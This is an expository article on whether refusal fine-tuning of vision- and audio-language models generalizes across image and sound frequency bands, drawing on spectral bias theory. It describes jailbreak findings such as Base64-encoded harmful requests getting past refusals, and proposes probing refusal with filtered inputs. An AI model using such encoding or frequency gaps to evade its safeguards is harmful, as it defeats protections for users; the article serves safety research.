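# Spectral bias and gaps in what safety fine-tuning covers

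## Refusal training and the frequencies in an image or a sound

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A developer first trains the model to predict a large and varied body of text (pretraining), then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of requests paired with the answers it should give. This set cannot include every form a harmful request might take, so the training's effectiveness depends heavily on how well the model generalizes to requests outside the set. The coverage of refusal training is the range of inputs on which it changes the model's behaviour as intended.

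Many language models now take images and sound as well as text, and those inputs vary in ways a typed sentence cannot. A photograph can lose its fine detail and remain recognisable as a blur, or lose its broad areas of light and dark and keep only its edges. Engineers call slow changes across an image, or over time in a sound, low frequencies, and fine detail high frequencies. Few researchers have directly tested whether refusal holds equally well across that range, or whether safety data should deliberately cover all of it. Refusal studies seldom sort their inputs by frequency, and most of the work on frequency concerns image classifiers, which label images and do not receive requests they could refuse.

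### How developers train a model to refuse

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current method. The engineers collected plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (requests dressed up to get past a refusal) and harmless requests that look harmful. A model given the written safety policy drafted several reasoned answers to each. A second model discarded drafts that helped with something harmful or refused something harmless, and another model rewrote the rest to stop them reciting the policy. The engineers then trained Beam on these requests and answers with the policy removed (supervised fine-tuning). After each round, they attacked the new model and added the successful attacks to the next round's data.

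During reinforcement learning, which came next, the model responded to further requests and a judge scored the responses. A response passed if it refused or redirected a harmful request or answered a harmless one. There were five harmful requests for every harmless one.

Some developers use preference training after the supervised stage, as Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, did for a model that takes sound as input. Their method, direct preference optimization, minimises

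$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. $P$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of it from the start of training, $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a setting for how strongly preferences count. For refusal, $x$ would be a harmful request, $y_w$ a refusal and $y_l$ a helpful answer, and the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the helpful answer. The loss is averaged only over the requests in the dataset, so the formula doesn't determine what the model does on any other request.

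The safety dataset is small compared with the rest of the model's training data. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens (word pieces). Reflection AI gave the safety training to a separate copy of the model and later merged that copy's behaviour into the final one. Even in that copy's training, safety examples made up 1.6% of the supervised data and 5% of the reinforcement learning mix. Varied safety examples are hard to collect because each one needs a judgment on whether the request is harmful and an answer that passes a check, while pretraining text needs neither. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes this as a data-coverage problem, because the finished dataset is only the observed part of what the developer wants refused and answered. Some harmful requests never yield an acceptable refusal and are dropped from the dataset, and harmless requests can be covered even more sparsely.

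Refusals vary less than the requests they answer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compared training on a stock refusal with training on a stock sentence unrelated to safety, and found that the two behaved alike. In both cases, the model was fitting one fixed output to many different inputs. Reasoned refusals like Beam's should be less affected because they vary with the request.

More varied safety data helps. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), adding just 2,000 varied safety examples made a model markedly safer, though training on harmful requests alone led to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Coverage can remain uneven even after a full modern training pipeline. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) scored 73.5 for safe output on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only 25.6 on harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks. Version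 3.1 raised those scores to 89.7 and 71.7, while the score on harmless prompts fell from 99.7 to 92.3.

### Mismatched generalization

The idea that refusal might fail in some regions of input and hold in others goes back to *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They observed that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its safety training didn't cover. When a request draws on such an ability, the model's answer can lack any safety considerations. They called this mismatched generalization.

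Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. On 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 3% in plain English and 34% when the requests were in Base64 with an instruction to reply in Base64. For Claude v1.3 the figures were 0% and 38%. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% and Claude none. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% of the fully encoded requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not follow Base64 at all. So the gap appeared only in models that could read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could not see the companies' training data, so their explanation is an inference from the models' behaviour.

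The problem persists in 2026, often in newer kinds of output. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found that five models refused the same harmful requests about images 31 to 59 percentage points less often when asked to mark a point or box on the image than when asked to answer in words. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusal in frontier models does not always carry over from chat to controlling a robot. The evidence on encoded text is now less clear. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that small open models refused over 90% of harmful requests written in look-alike characters, but one of them also refused 99% of the harmless ones.

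### Frequency in a row of four pixels

A row of four pixels with brightness 8, 6, 8, 6 has an average of 7, and each pixel is 1 above or 1 below it. The row is therefore the sum of a constant 7, 7, 7, 7 and an alternation 1, −1, 1, −1. The constant part does not change across the row, so its frequency is zero. The alternation goes up and down twice, which is the highest frequency four pixels can represent.

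A low-pass filter keeps only the slow part of the row 8, 6, 8, 6 and leaves 7, 7, 7, 7, an even grey. A high-pass filter keeps only the fast part and leaves 1, −1, 1, −1, which is the pattern without the overall brightness. Adding the two results gives back the original row. Frequency depends on how the values are arranged, so reordering the same pixels as 8, 8, 6, 6 keeps the average at 7 but changes the remainder to 1, 1, −1, −1, which rises and falls only once.

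The discrete Fourier transform does this splitting for a row of any length. For $N$ pixels $x[0], \dots, x[N-1]$ it computes, for each frequency $k$,

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

which measures how strongly the row matches a wave with $k$ cycles. For 8, 6, 8, 6 the results, divided by 4, are 7, 0, 1, 0: a constant of 7, nothing at one cycle, and 1 at two cycles. (The last entry mirrors the one-cycle entry.) An image needs waves in two directions, across and down, but the procedure is the same. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, define a low-pass filter of bandwidth $B$ as keeping a $B \times B$ square of components around the lowest frequency, setting the rest to zero and transforming back. Their high-pass filter does the same around the highest.

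Energy means the sum of squared values. The row 8, 6, 8, 6 has energy 200, with 196 from the constant and 4 from the alternation. Real photographs also have most of their energy at low frequencies. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives the example of an image of tree trunks without leaves, whose power (energy at each frequency) is concentrated at the low end. Leaves would add power at the high end. The decline in power is regular across natural images. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged the spectra of 12,000 patches and found that power falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so a component at twice the frequency has about a quarter of the power.

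How much energy the high frequencies hold depends on the cutoff. Under an exact inverse-square law, every doubling of frequency (1 to 2 cycles, 2 to 4, and so on) holds the same total energy, because there are more components at higher frequencies. But splitting the frequency range of a 224-pixel image at its midpoint leaves about 85% of the energy in the lower half, excluding the constant component. Removing the lower half therefore takes out far more energy than removing the upper half.

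A frequency band with little energy can still carry useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on severely filtered photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled set. With only low frequencies left, the pictures looked like globs of colour, but accuracy still exceeded 30%. With only high frequencies left, people could barely see the content, but accuracy reached 50%. Both bands therefore carry usable signal. Because those networks learned from filtered images, the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on ordinary pictures would use both bands, and it didn't test refusal.

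### How images and sound reach a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, and an audio-language model is one that also takes sound. In most of these models, an encoder, a separate neural network, turns the image or recording into lists of numbers. A projection, usually one or two small layers, converts those lists to the size the language model takes as input. The language model then processes them as tokens alongside the text tokens. Information in a frequency band can be lost at several points in this process.

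Most of the models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) first resize the user's image to fit a budget of between 70 and 1,120 tokens. The encoder then takes the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and pooling merges each block of three by three patches into one token, so each token covers a square of 48 by 48 pixels. At the smallest budget, an image of 1,600 pixels on each side shrinks to 384 pixels a side, which is too small to hold any pattern that repeats more often than about every eight original pixels. Such detail is lost before the encoder runs, or turns into a false coarser pattern if the resizing does not smooth the image first. At the largest budget, the same image comes out at 1,584 pixels a side and keeps nearly all its detail. If a tester adds fine noise to an image and sees no effect on refusal, the resizing may have removed the noise before it reached the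 encoder.

*Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) tested how well a linear formula could predict the energy in each of 12 frequency bands of an image from the internal activations of two widely used families of vision encoder, CLIP and DINOv2. The average correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 just after the image enters as patches, rose to between 0.71 and 0.76 in the middle layers, and then fell by 17% to 27% towards the end. CLIP's projection into the space it shares with text lost almost no more of this frequency information than any compression to that size would.

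They read the low starting figure as a sign that the patch step acts like a low-pass filter, which seems too strong. Energy is a squared quantity and the patch step is linear, so a linear formula would do badly there even if no detail had been lost. The middle layers also could not have recovered a band that the patches had already destroyed. The later decline is more interesting for refusal, although the language model may still be able to use information that a linear formula misses.

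For sound, Chu and colleagues resample every recording to 16,000 values per second, which removes anything above 8,000 cycles per second. They then measure the energy in 128 frequency channels over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. The channels are wider at higher pitches, so fine distinctions between high pitches blur. Each frame from the encoder covers about 40 milliseconds. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes nearly the same processing, with a two-layer projection into the language model.

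Some models have no encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, for example, uses a lightweight projection to feed 48-by-48-pixel image patches and 40-millisecond slices of raw sound (640 numbers per slice) directly into the language model. A result about frequency from one design may well not transfer to the other.

### The hypothesis and what a test needs

Carried over to frequency, mismatched generalization gives a definite hypothesis. Refusal may hold for harmful images and sounds that resemble the training examples in some frequency bands, and fail for those altered in other bands, even though the model can still make out the content. Write $r_{\text{harmful}}(b)$ and $r_{\text{harmless}}(b)$ for the share of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses after a change in band $b$. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between two such rates the harm gap:

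$$\Delta(b) = r_{\text{harmful}}(b) - r_{\text{harmless}}(b)$$

The hypothesis predicts that for some bands $\Delta(b)$ falls well below its value on unaltered inputs while the content stays readable. It can fall because the model refuses fewer harmful requests or because it refuses more harmless ones. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found signs of the second effect, as small changes to an image, including background noise, triggered refusals of harmless requests. It did not sort the changes by band, so it only makes the hypothesis plausible. Spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones, does not settle the question either, because "frequency" there refers to how fast a model's output changes as its input varies, not to the frequencies within an image or a sound.

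A test needs a definition of frequency, a measurement of refusal, and controls. The definition must specify where each frequency band begins and ends and how strong a change it receives, but text has no natural scale on which to base these choices. The judge used to measure refusal must also work on harmless inputs. When Zhang and colleagues ran an automatic jailbreak judge on answers to harmless questions that involved no attack, it labeled 61% to 70% of them successful jailbreaks.

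Their experiments also show why the controls matter. Llama-3.1-8B had a harm gap of 0.83 on plain requests. Wrapping the same requests in the attack's instructions, without changing any of their characters, cut the gap to 0.16, so most of the apparent effect of the encoding came from the wrapper. Mistral-7B could not read one set of unusual letters, so it refused every request written in them, harmful or harmless. Images need a further control, because attaching even a blank one, which has no frequency content, can change when a model refuses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a blank image clearly shifted how risky a request had to seem before the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings. Ten became stricter and seven looser.

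## Which frequency to test and what spectral bias theory predicts

Neural network researchers use "frequency" for two different quantities, and it is easy to measure one and explain the result with a theory about the other. Filters act on input frequency, which refers to the frequencies within an image or a sound. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how fast a model's output changes as its input varies.

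### Two rules for a two-pixel image

The smallest image with both a low and a high frequency is a pair of pixels $(a, b)$, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The low-frequency component is the sum $a+b$, which measures overall brightness. The high-frequency component is the difference $a-b$, which measures contrast.

Suppose a model flags an image if $a-b$ is positive. This contrast rule uses only the high-frequency component, but it is a very simple function of that component because the answer changes only once as $a-b$ rises from −1 to 1.

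Suppose the model flags an image if $\sin(20(a+b))$ is positive. This rule uses only the image's low-frequency component, yet its answer changes 12 times as $a+b$ rises from 0 to 2. Brightening both pixels by 0.08 reverses the answer for nearly every image.

A low-pass filter replaces both pixels with their average. The contrast rule then never flags anything, while the brightness rule works as before. A high-pass filter removes the average and has the opposite effect. Filtering therefore shows which component a rule depends on, but not how complicated the rule is. The same goes for a Fourier heat map, which charts a model's error under noise of one input frequency at a time. (Text has no pixels to filter, and the nearest thing to function frequency there is sensitivity, or how often changing one word changes the output.)

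*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls the two quantities image frequency and response frequency, and states that its principle concerns response frequency. Its example is a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones as a function of 784 pixel values. If the function has strong high frequencies along one pixel's axis, a small change to that pixel can change the output a lot. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts earlier research in the same way and notes reports of a low-to-high learning order for both quantities. The order may well hold for input frequency in some models, but that claim needs separate evidence.

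### Fitting sums of sine waves

The best-known demonstration of spectral bias is a curve-fitting experiment by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network six layers deep and 256 units wide to reproduce a curve from 200 evenly spaced points. The curve was the sum of ten sine waves with 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles, each shifted by a random amount. Every 100 training steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The input was a single number, so it had no frequency content that could confuse the result.

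The network learned the slow waves first. It did so again in a second experiment, where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, giving the fastest wave 100 times the energy of the slowest. This suggests that the network was not simply fitting whatever reduced its error most.

They then moved the weights of trained networks a set distance in random directions. The fast waves degraded much sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that a network can express fast waves only with finely tuned weights. If the same were true of refusal, further fine-tuning might damage the narrow exceptions in a refusal rule before the broad rule. That is a guess, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions.

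Rahaman and colleagues also tested real images, using two classes of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added a wave to the training labels, so that each image's label depended partly on its overall pixel magnitude. Slow waves hurt performance on new images. Fast waves did little damage to the best score because the network learned the true labels before the noise, so stopping training at the right moment would have left the noise out.

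Their last set of experiments showed that the shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns fast waves. They placed the data along a closed curve in a plane, shaped like a flower with $L$ petals, and trained the network to learn a wave that ran along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned fast waves.

For example, the distance from the centre to a point on the flower is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi L z)$, where $z$ is the position along the curve. With 20 petals ($L = 20$), the wave $\sin(2\pi \cdot 20z)$ oscillates 20 times in one circuit. This wave also equals twice the distance from the centre, minus 2, which is a smooth function of position in the plane. The network can therefore produce all 20 oscillations by learning this smooth function.

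A function's frequency therefore depends on the coordinates a network receives. In a vision-language model, the language model works on the encoder's output, not on pixels. A refusal rule may be very complicated as a function of pixels but simple as a function of the encoder's features, or the reverse.

### Why some errors take longer to correct

The usual explanation for the learning order starts from a single training step. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, set it out for the squared-error loss. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, let $\theta$ be its weights, and let $u_j = f(x_j) - y_j$ be the error on training example $j$. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta \sum_j u_j \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. If the step is small, the output on any input $x$ changes by

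$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_j K(x, x_j)\, u_j, \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. $K(x, x_j)$ measures how much a correction on example $j$ also changes the output on $x$. If it is zero for every training example, training does not change the output on $x$. In this approximation, refusal training makes the model more likely to refuse an image outside the safety set only if $K$ is nonzero between that image and at least one image in the set.

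Now consider only the training examples, and assume that $K$ stays fixed during training. Each step multiplies the list of errors $u$ by $I - \eta K$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors that $K$ rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. If $c_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the errors, then after $t$ steps

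$$c_k(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_k)^t\, c_k(0) \approx e^{-\eta \lambda_k t}\, c_k(0)$$

Each pattern decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1% of its starting size when $e^{-\eta t} = 0.01$, which means $\eta t \approx 4.605$. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 is then still at $e^{-0.01 \times 4.605} \approx 95.5\%$ of its starting size, and it takes 100 times as many steps to reach 1%. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) defines spectral bias in these terms, as severe when the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and mild when they cluster.

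Frequency enters the derivation through the shape of the eigenvectors. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) worked out this shape for inputs spaced evenly around a circle in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*. The eigenvectors there are sine and cosine waves, and the eigenvalue of a wave with $k$ cycles shrinks roughly as $1/k^2$, so the time needed to learn it grows as $k^2$. The researchers also timed shallow and deep networks and found that learning time grew as a power of $k$, with exponents between 1.94 and 2.15.

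In one illustration, their network fitted a wave of 4 cycles after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 passes, or 440 times as many, to add a wave of 14 cycles. The $k^2$ rule gives a ratio of about 12, so the illustration is better evidence that networks learn lower frequencies first than it is for the rule.

Evenly spaced inputs on a circle are a special case. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained five kinds of model to solve the Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics, and examined the kernel late in training. In nonlinear dense networks, each slow eigenvector mixed all frequencies, and the remaining error was about the same size at every frequency. The relative error was larger at high frequencies because the correct solution has less energy there, not because the network learned them more slowly.

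Anyone who reports errors relative to the signal in each band could be misled in the same way. This objection doesn't apply to the sine-wave experiment, because its waves had equal or rising amplitudes.

### When high input frequencies are slow to learn

Ainslie and colleagues' analysis of linear models connects input frequency to learning speed. A linear model multiplies each component of the input by a weight and adds up the results. The error in each weight decays as $e^{-\sigma^2 t}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the corresponding component in the training data. A component that hardly varies gives the model little to learn from, so the error in its weight shrinks more slowly.

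Power in natural images falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so a component at ten times the frequency has about 1% of the variance. This gives the same eigenvalues as in the example above, 1 and 0.01. A linear model trained on raw photographs would therefore be slow to learn anything that depends on fine detail, including the contrast rule for two pixels, even though that rule is simple.

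The variance in the data causes this effect. When Ainslie and colleagues gave every frequency equal variance, their linear theory predicted that all of them would be learned at the same rate. Refusal training also acts on encoded features rather than raw pixels, and the encoder may amplify some weak components and suppress some strong ones. Testing whether the effect applies to refusal would require measuring the variance of each frequency band in the features that the language model receives.

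### Regions with little data

How many training examples fall in a region of input space also matters. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, extended the kernel analysis to unevenly distributed data. They found that the time to learn a wave of frequency $\kappa$ near an input $x$ grows as

$$\frac{\kappa^d}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of training examples around $x$. The inputs lie on a circle for $d = 2$ and on an ordinary sphere for $d = 3$. For the circle they proved a version of this result, in which the lowest density anywhere sets the time for the whole function. For higher dimensions it is a conjecture based on simulations.

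They tested the formula on a circle divided into three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The learning speeds were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89, very close to the prediction. On a sphere with two halves, density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave time ratios of only 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. They attributed the shortfall to uneven sampling.

This is the closest spectral bias theory comes to a statement about coverage. On the circle, a region with a quarter of the data takes four times as long to learn a given wave. In the time the dense region takes to learn waves of 10 cycles, the sparse region learns only waves of up to 5. If a safety set contains thousands of ordinary harmful photographs and a handful of high-pass filtered ones, the formula suggests that the model will learn a cruder refusal rule for the filtered ones, and learn it later. This is an inference, and it assumes that the model represents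 filtered photographs as a separate region. If the encoder maps a filtered photograph to nearly the same features as the original, the original's neighbours also count towards the density around the filtered one.

Uneven density also complicates early stopping. In an example from Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 passes through the data to learn the slow part of the target in the sparse region. By then it had fitted most of the fast part in the dense region. If the fast part is noise, no single stopping point suits both regions. A developer who stops refusal training when the common cases look right may stop before the model has learned the rare ones.

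The formula covers regions with some training data. In a region with none, the network's output depends on how the kernel extends the fit from training points elsewhere. In the 2019 paper, Basri and colleagues left part of the input space without training points, and the network produced a low-frequency wave there instead of a more direct curve.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that the theory's proofs cover uniform data or data with constant density within each region, whereas most real training sets are highly clustered. Researchers still observe the bias on clustered data, but in 2022 they had no theory for it.

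### Measurements on image classifiers

A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and computing the Fourier transform of a function with that many inputs is infeasible. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) presents two ways to avoid this computation for image classifiers.

For one of them, they extended the label-noise method of Rahaman and colleagues to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They computed a sine wave from each image's overall pixel magnitude. The wave's value set how much of the label's probability they moved from the correct class to all ten classes equally. They then checked whether the trained network reproduced the wave on new images. The network learned slow waves almost at once but never learned waves above a certain frequency in 250 passes through the data, so spectral bias exists in realistic classifiers.

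A variant of this experiment combines the two meanings of frequency. The wave depended on how strongly an image contained a particular striped pattern. The fineness of the stripes, which is the input frequency, varied while the function frequency stayed fixed. The networks learned the wave most easily when the stripes were coarse.

That does look like a bias against high input frequencies. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offer several possible causes but don't settle on one: natural images vary more along coarse patterns, which acts like a higher density of examples; fine patterns have smaller magnitudes; or the convolutional design of the networks favours coarse patterns whatever the data. The cause matters for refusal because many vision-language models use encoders that cut the image into patches. An effect of the data would probably carry over to those encoders, but an effect of convolution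 might not. Training the same network on images with equal power in every frequency band would help distinguish the two.

Their other method needs no retraining. They blended one validation image into another in 50 to 100 steps and recorded the classifier's output at each step. They took a Fourier transform of those outputs to measure how fast the function changed along the path. On CIFAR-10, they used 200 image pairs within each class and 200 across each pair of classes.

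As training went on, the function became smoother between images of the same class and changed faster between images of different classes. More accurate models had a wider gap between the two, whether the accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more data or better augmentation. Very strong Mixup, an augmentation that blends training images, was an exception that reduced both the gap and the accuracy. A good classifier is therefore smooth within classes but changes sharply between them.

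On ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset, the gap between the two kinds of path also widened with training. But the function sometimes changed faster within classes too, especially in classes whose images vary a lot.

"Harmful" images are far more varied than any ImageNet class. They include weapons, forged documents, and photographs that are harmful only alongside a particular question. A good refusal rule therefore probably needs higher function frequencies than a rule for recognising cats. A tester could check this by gradually blending a harmful image into a harmless one, keeping the accompanying question fixed, and recording the probability of refusal at each step. However, blended photographs look unnatural, so the blending itself might cause a jump in refusal halfway along the path.

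### Activation functions and untrained networks

Whether a network shows spectral bias depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, compared three activation functions on the target $\sin x + \sin 3x + \sin 5x$. Networks with ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged) and with tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) learned the low-frequency waves first. Networks with a "hat" function, which rises and then falls back to zero, showed no such order.

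The eigenvalues explain the difference. In a simplified network where only the output weights are trained, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as the fourth power of the network's width for ReLU but stays bounded for a suitably scaled hat function.

This can be true even though Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that wider classifiers learned high-frequency waves more readily. Hong and colleagues compare the patterns a network learns fastest and slowest, out of all those it can express, and a wider network can express additional, finer patterns that it learns even more slowly. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared how well networks of different widths learned the same wave.

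*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) also reports that the strength of the bias depends crucially on the activation function, and that the high-frequency part of the error often remains after the overall loss has effectively levelled off. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the exceptions in its data.

Some of the preference for low-frequency functions exists before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs and measured the average frequency of the resulting functions. Practically all random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, greater depth and larger weights greatly raised the frequency.

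Other components of modern networks also affect the frequency. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, stopped the size of the weights from affecting it. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised it. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine all of these, and transformers with random weights produced simple sequences. A low-frequency preference is therefore a reasonable default assumption for transformers, but its strength in a particular model needs to be measured.

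Much of the theory also assumes the squared-error loss, which developers rarely use to train refusals. This may matter less than it seems, because Xu and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also learn low frequencies before high ones.

### Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network

Spectral bias theory differs most from refusal training in the initial weights. The proofs about sine waves assume a network with random weights, whereas a developer fine-tunes a model already trained on trillions of words and often millions of images. The derivation still works if the weights change only slightly, but the kernel now comes from the pretrained model's gradients. The patterns learned fastest are then distinctions that pretraining has made easy to adjust, and there is no reason to expect these to be low-frequency waves in pixel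 space. A pretrained model might learn to distinguish photographs of kitchen knives from photographs of combat knives in a few steps, but need far longer to learn a simpler distinction that pretraining never required.

In 2026, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, used a pretrained kernel to study how fine-tuning on a few examples changes behaviour elsewhere. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on a separate set of evaluation inputs, and prove that it is at least

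$$c \left(\frac{\gamma\, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $\lVert r_0 \rVert$ is the size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and $c$ is a constant. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest change in the outputs on the fine-tuning examples that a unit change in the weights can cause. The overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest change in the outputs on the evaluation inputs that a unit change in the weights can cause, in the directions fine-tuning uses. If the overlap is large, correcting the examples must also change the outputs on the evaluation inputs, however small the update. The result assumes squared-error loss, nearly linear behaviour around the starting weights, and very few examples. It weakens as the fine-tuning set grows.

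They tested the idea on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. They pretrained the models on two populations of synthetic inputs, changed the labels of 32 examples from one population, fine-tuned, and measured the change on the other. This spillover closely tracked the overlap. In the attention network, a penalty on weight changes kept the weights closer to their starting values, but large overlaps still produced large spillover.

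In a further experiment, spillover grew as the second population moved farther away. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that distance between inputs does not explain spillover. They are right, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. They moved the population away by scaling up its inputs, and a linear model's output changes in proportion to the size of its input, so the scaling itself produced much of the growth.

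A developer wants refusal to carry over from ordinary harmful photographs to blurred ones, but not to harmless photographs. The bound concerns only the size of the change, not its direction, so it can't be used to distinguish between these cases. But it does give a reason not to judge coverage by how different two images look. A high-pass filtered photograph has very different pixel values from the original, yet refusal may still carry over to it if the model's gradients on the two are similar. A tester could compute that similarity directly for an open-weight model.

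### What follows for a small safety set

Everything in this part is inference from the theory and the classifier experiments, none of which measured refusal.

The clearest prediction is that a model fine-tuned briefly on a small safety set will learn a coarse refusal rule and miss the fine exceptions. Consider six requests that the model represents almost identically, five of them harmful and one harmless. The target is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, and the model starts at 0 for all six. Suppose the error that all six share has an eigenvalue of 1, and every pattern of differences among them has an eigenvalue of 0.01. When the shared error has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the model's output is about 0.83 for the harmful requests and 0.79 for the harmless one, so it would refuse all six. The output for the harmless request drops below 0.5 only after about 11 times as much training.

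With five harmless requests and one harmful one, the same arithmetic gives an output of about 0.20 for the harmful request, and the model answers it. Coarseness can therefore cause over-refusal in one neighbourhood and harmful compliance in another. It could help explain why training on harmful requests alone made models over-refuse in *WildTeaming at Scale*, although almost any theory would predict over-refusal from a training set with no harmless requests.

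The size of the problem depends on the pretrained model. If the model already represents the odd request differently from its neighbours, the eigenvalue for that difference is larger and the model learns the exception sooner. Stopping early makes the problem worse, because the training algorithm can't distinguish a genuine exception from a mislabelled example. Stopping early prevented the digit classifier from fitting label noise, but it would also have prevented it from learning real exceptions.

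A developer can estimate how much of a safety set consists of such exceptions. Xu and colleagues split the labels of a dataset into a smooth part and a remainder by replacing each label with a weighted average over nearby examples:

$$y_i^{\text{low}} = \frac{\sum_j y_j\, e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\delta}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\delta}}$$

$\delta$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as nearby. They used pixel values for $x$, but for refusal the model's internal features would be better. If $y$ is 1 for requests the model should refuse and 0 for the rest, the exceptions are the examples where $y_i$ differs most from $y_i^{\text{low}}$. Comparing the model's refusals with each part separately would show whether it had learned only the smooth part.

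Spectral bias alone does not predict that refusal will fail on high-frequency inputs. A coarse rule can depend entirely on fine detail, as the contrast rule does. Such a rule would survive a high-pass filter and fail under a low-pass one. Predicting failure in a high-frequency band requires a further premise, such as that the band varies too little in the features the language model receives, that the safety set contains too few examples altered in that band, or that the kernel links those inputs only weakly to the rest of the set. Any of these could equally be true of a low-frequency band.

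The two kinds of failure should also produce different test results. If the refusal rule is too coarse, mistakes should cluster around borderline requests on both unaltered and filtered images. If refusal training does not cover a frequency band, the model should answer even flagrantly harmful requests in that band while refusing the same requests when the image is unaltered. A test set needs both borderline and flagrantly harmful requests to distinguish the two failures.

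## Mapping a model's sensitivity to each frequency band

A tester has to measure which frequency bands a particular model is sensitive to, because theory doesn't settle it. The usual tool is the Fourier heat map, which Yin and colleagues used on image classifiers in 2019. Other researchers have since run band tests on CLIP and on full vision-language models, and their results partly disagree. All of these tests measure how noise or filtering affects a model's answers or internal features, but none measures refusal.

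### How to make a Fourier heat map

1. Choose a frequency $(i, j)$, meaning $i$ cycles down the image and $j$ cycles across it.
2. Build a pattern $U_{i,j}$ that contains only this frequency, which looks like evenly spaced stripes. Scale it to a norm of 1. (The norm is the square root of the energy.)
3. Multiply the pattern by a strength $v$ and a random sign $r$, either +1 or −1, and add it to the image $X$:

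$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

4. Run the model on many images altered in this way and record its error rate.
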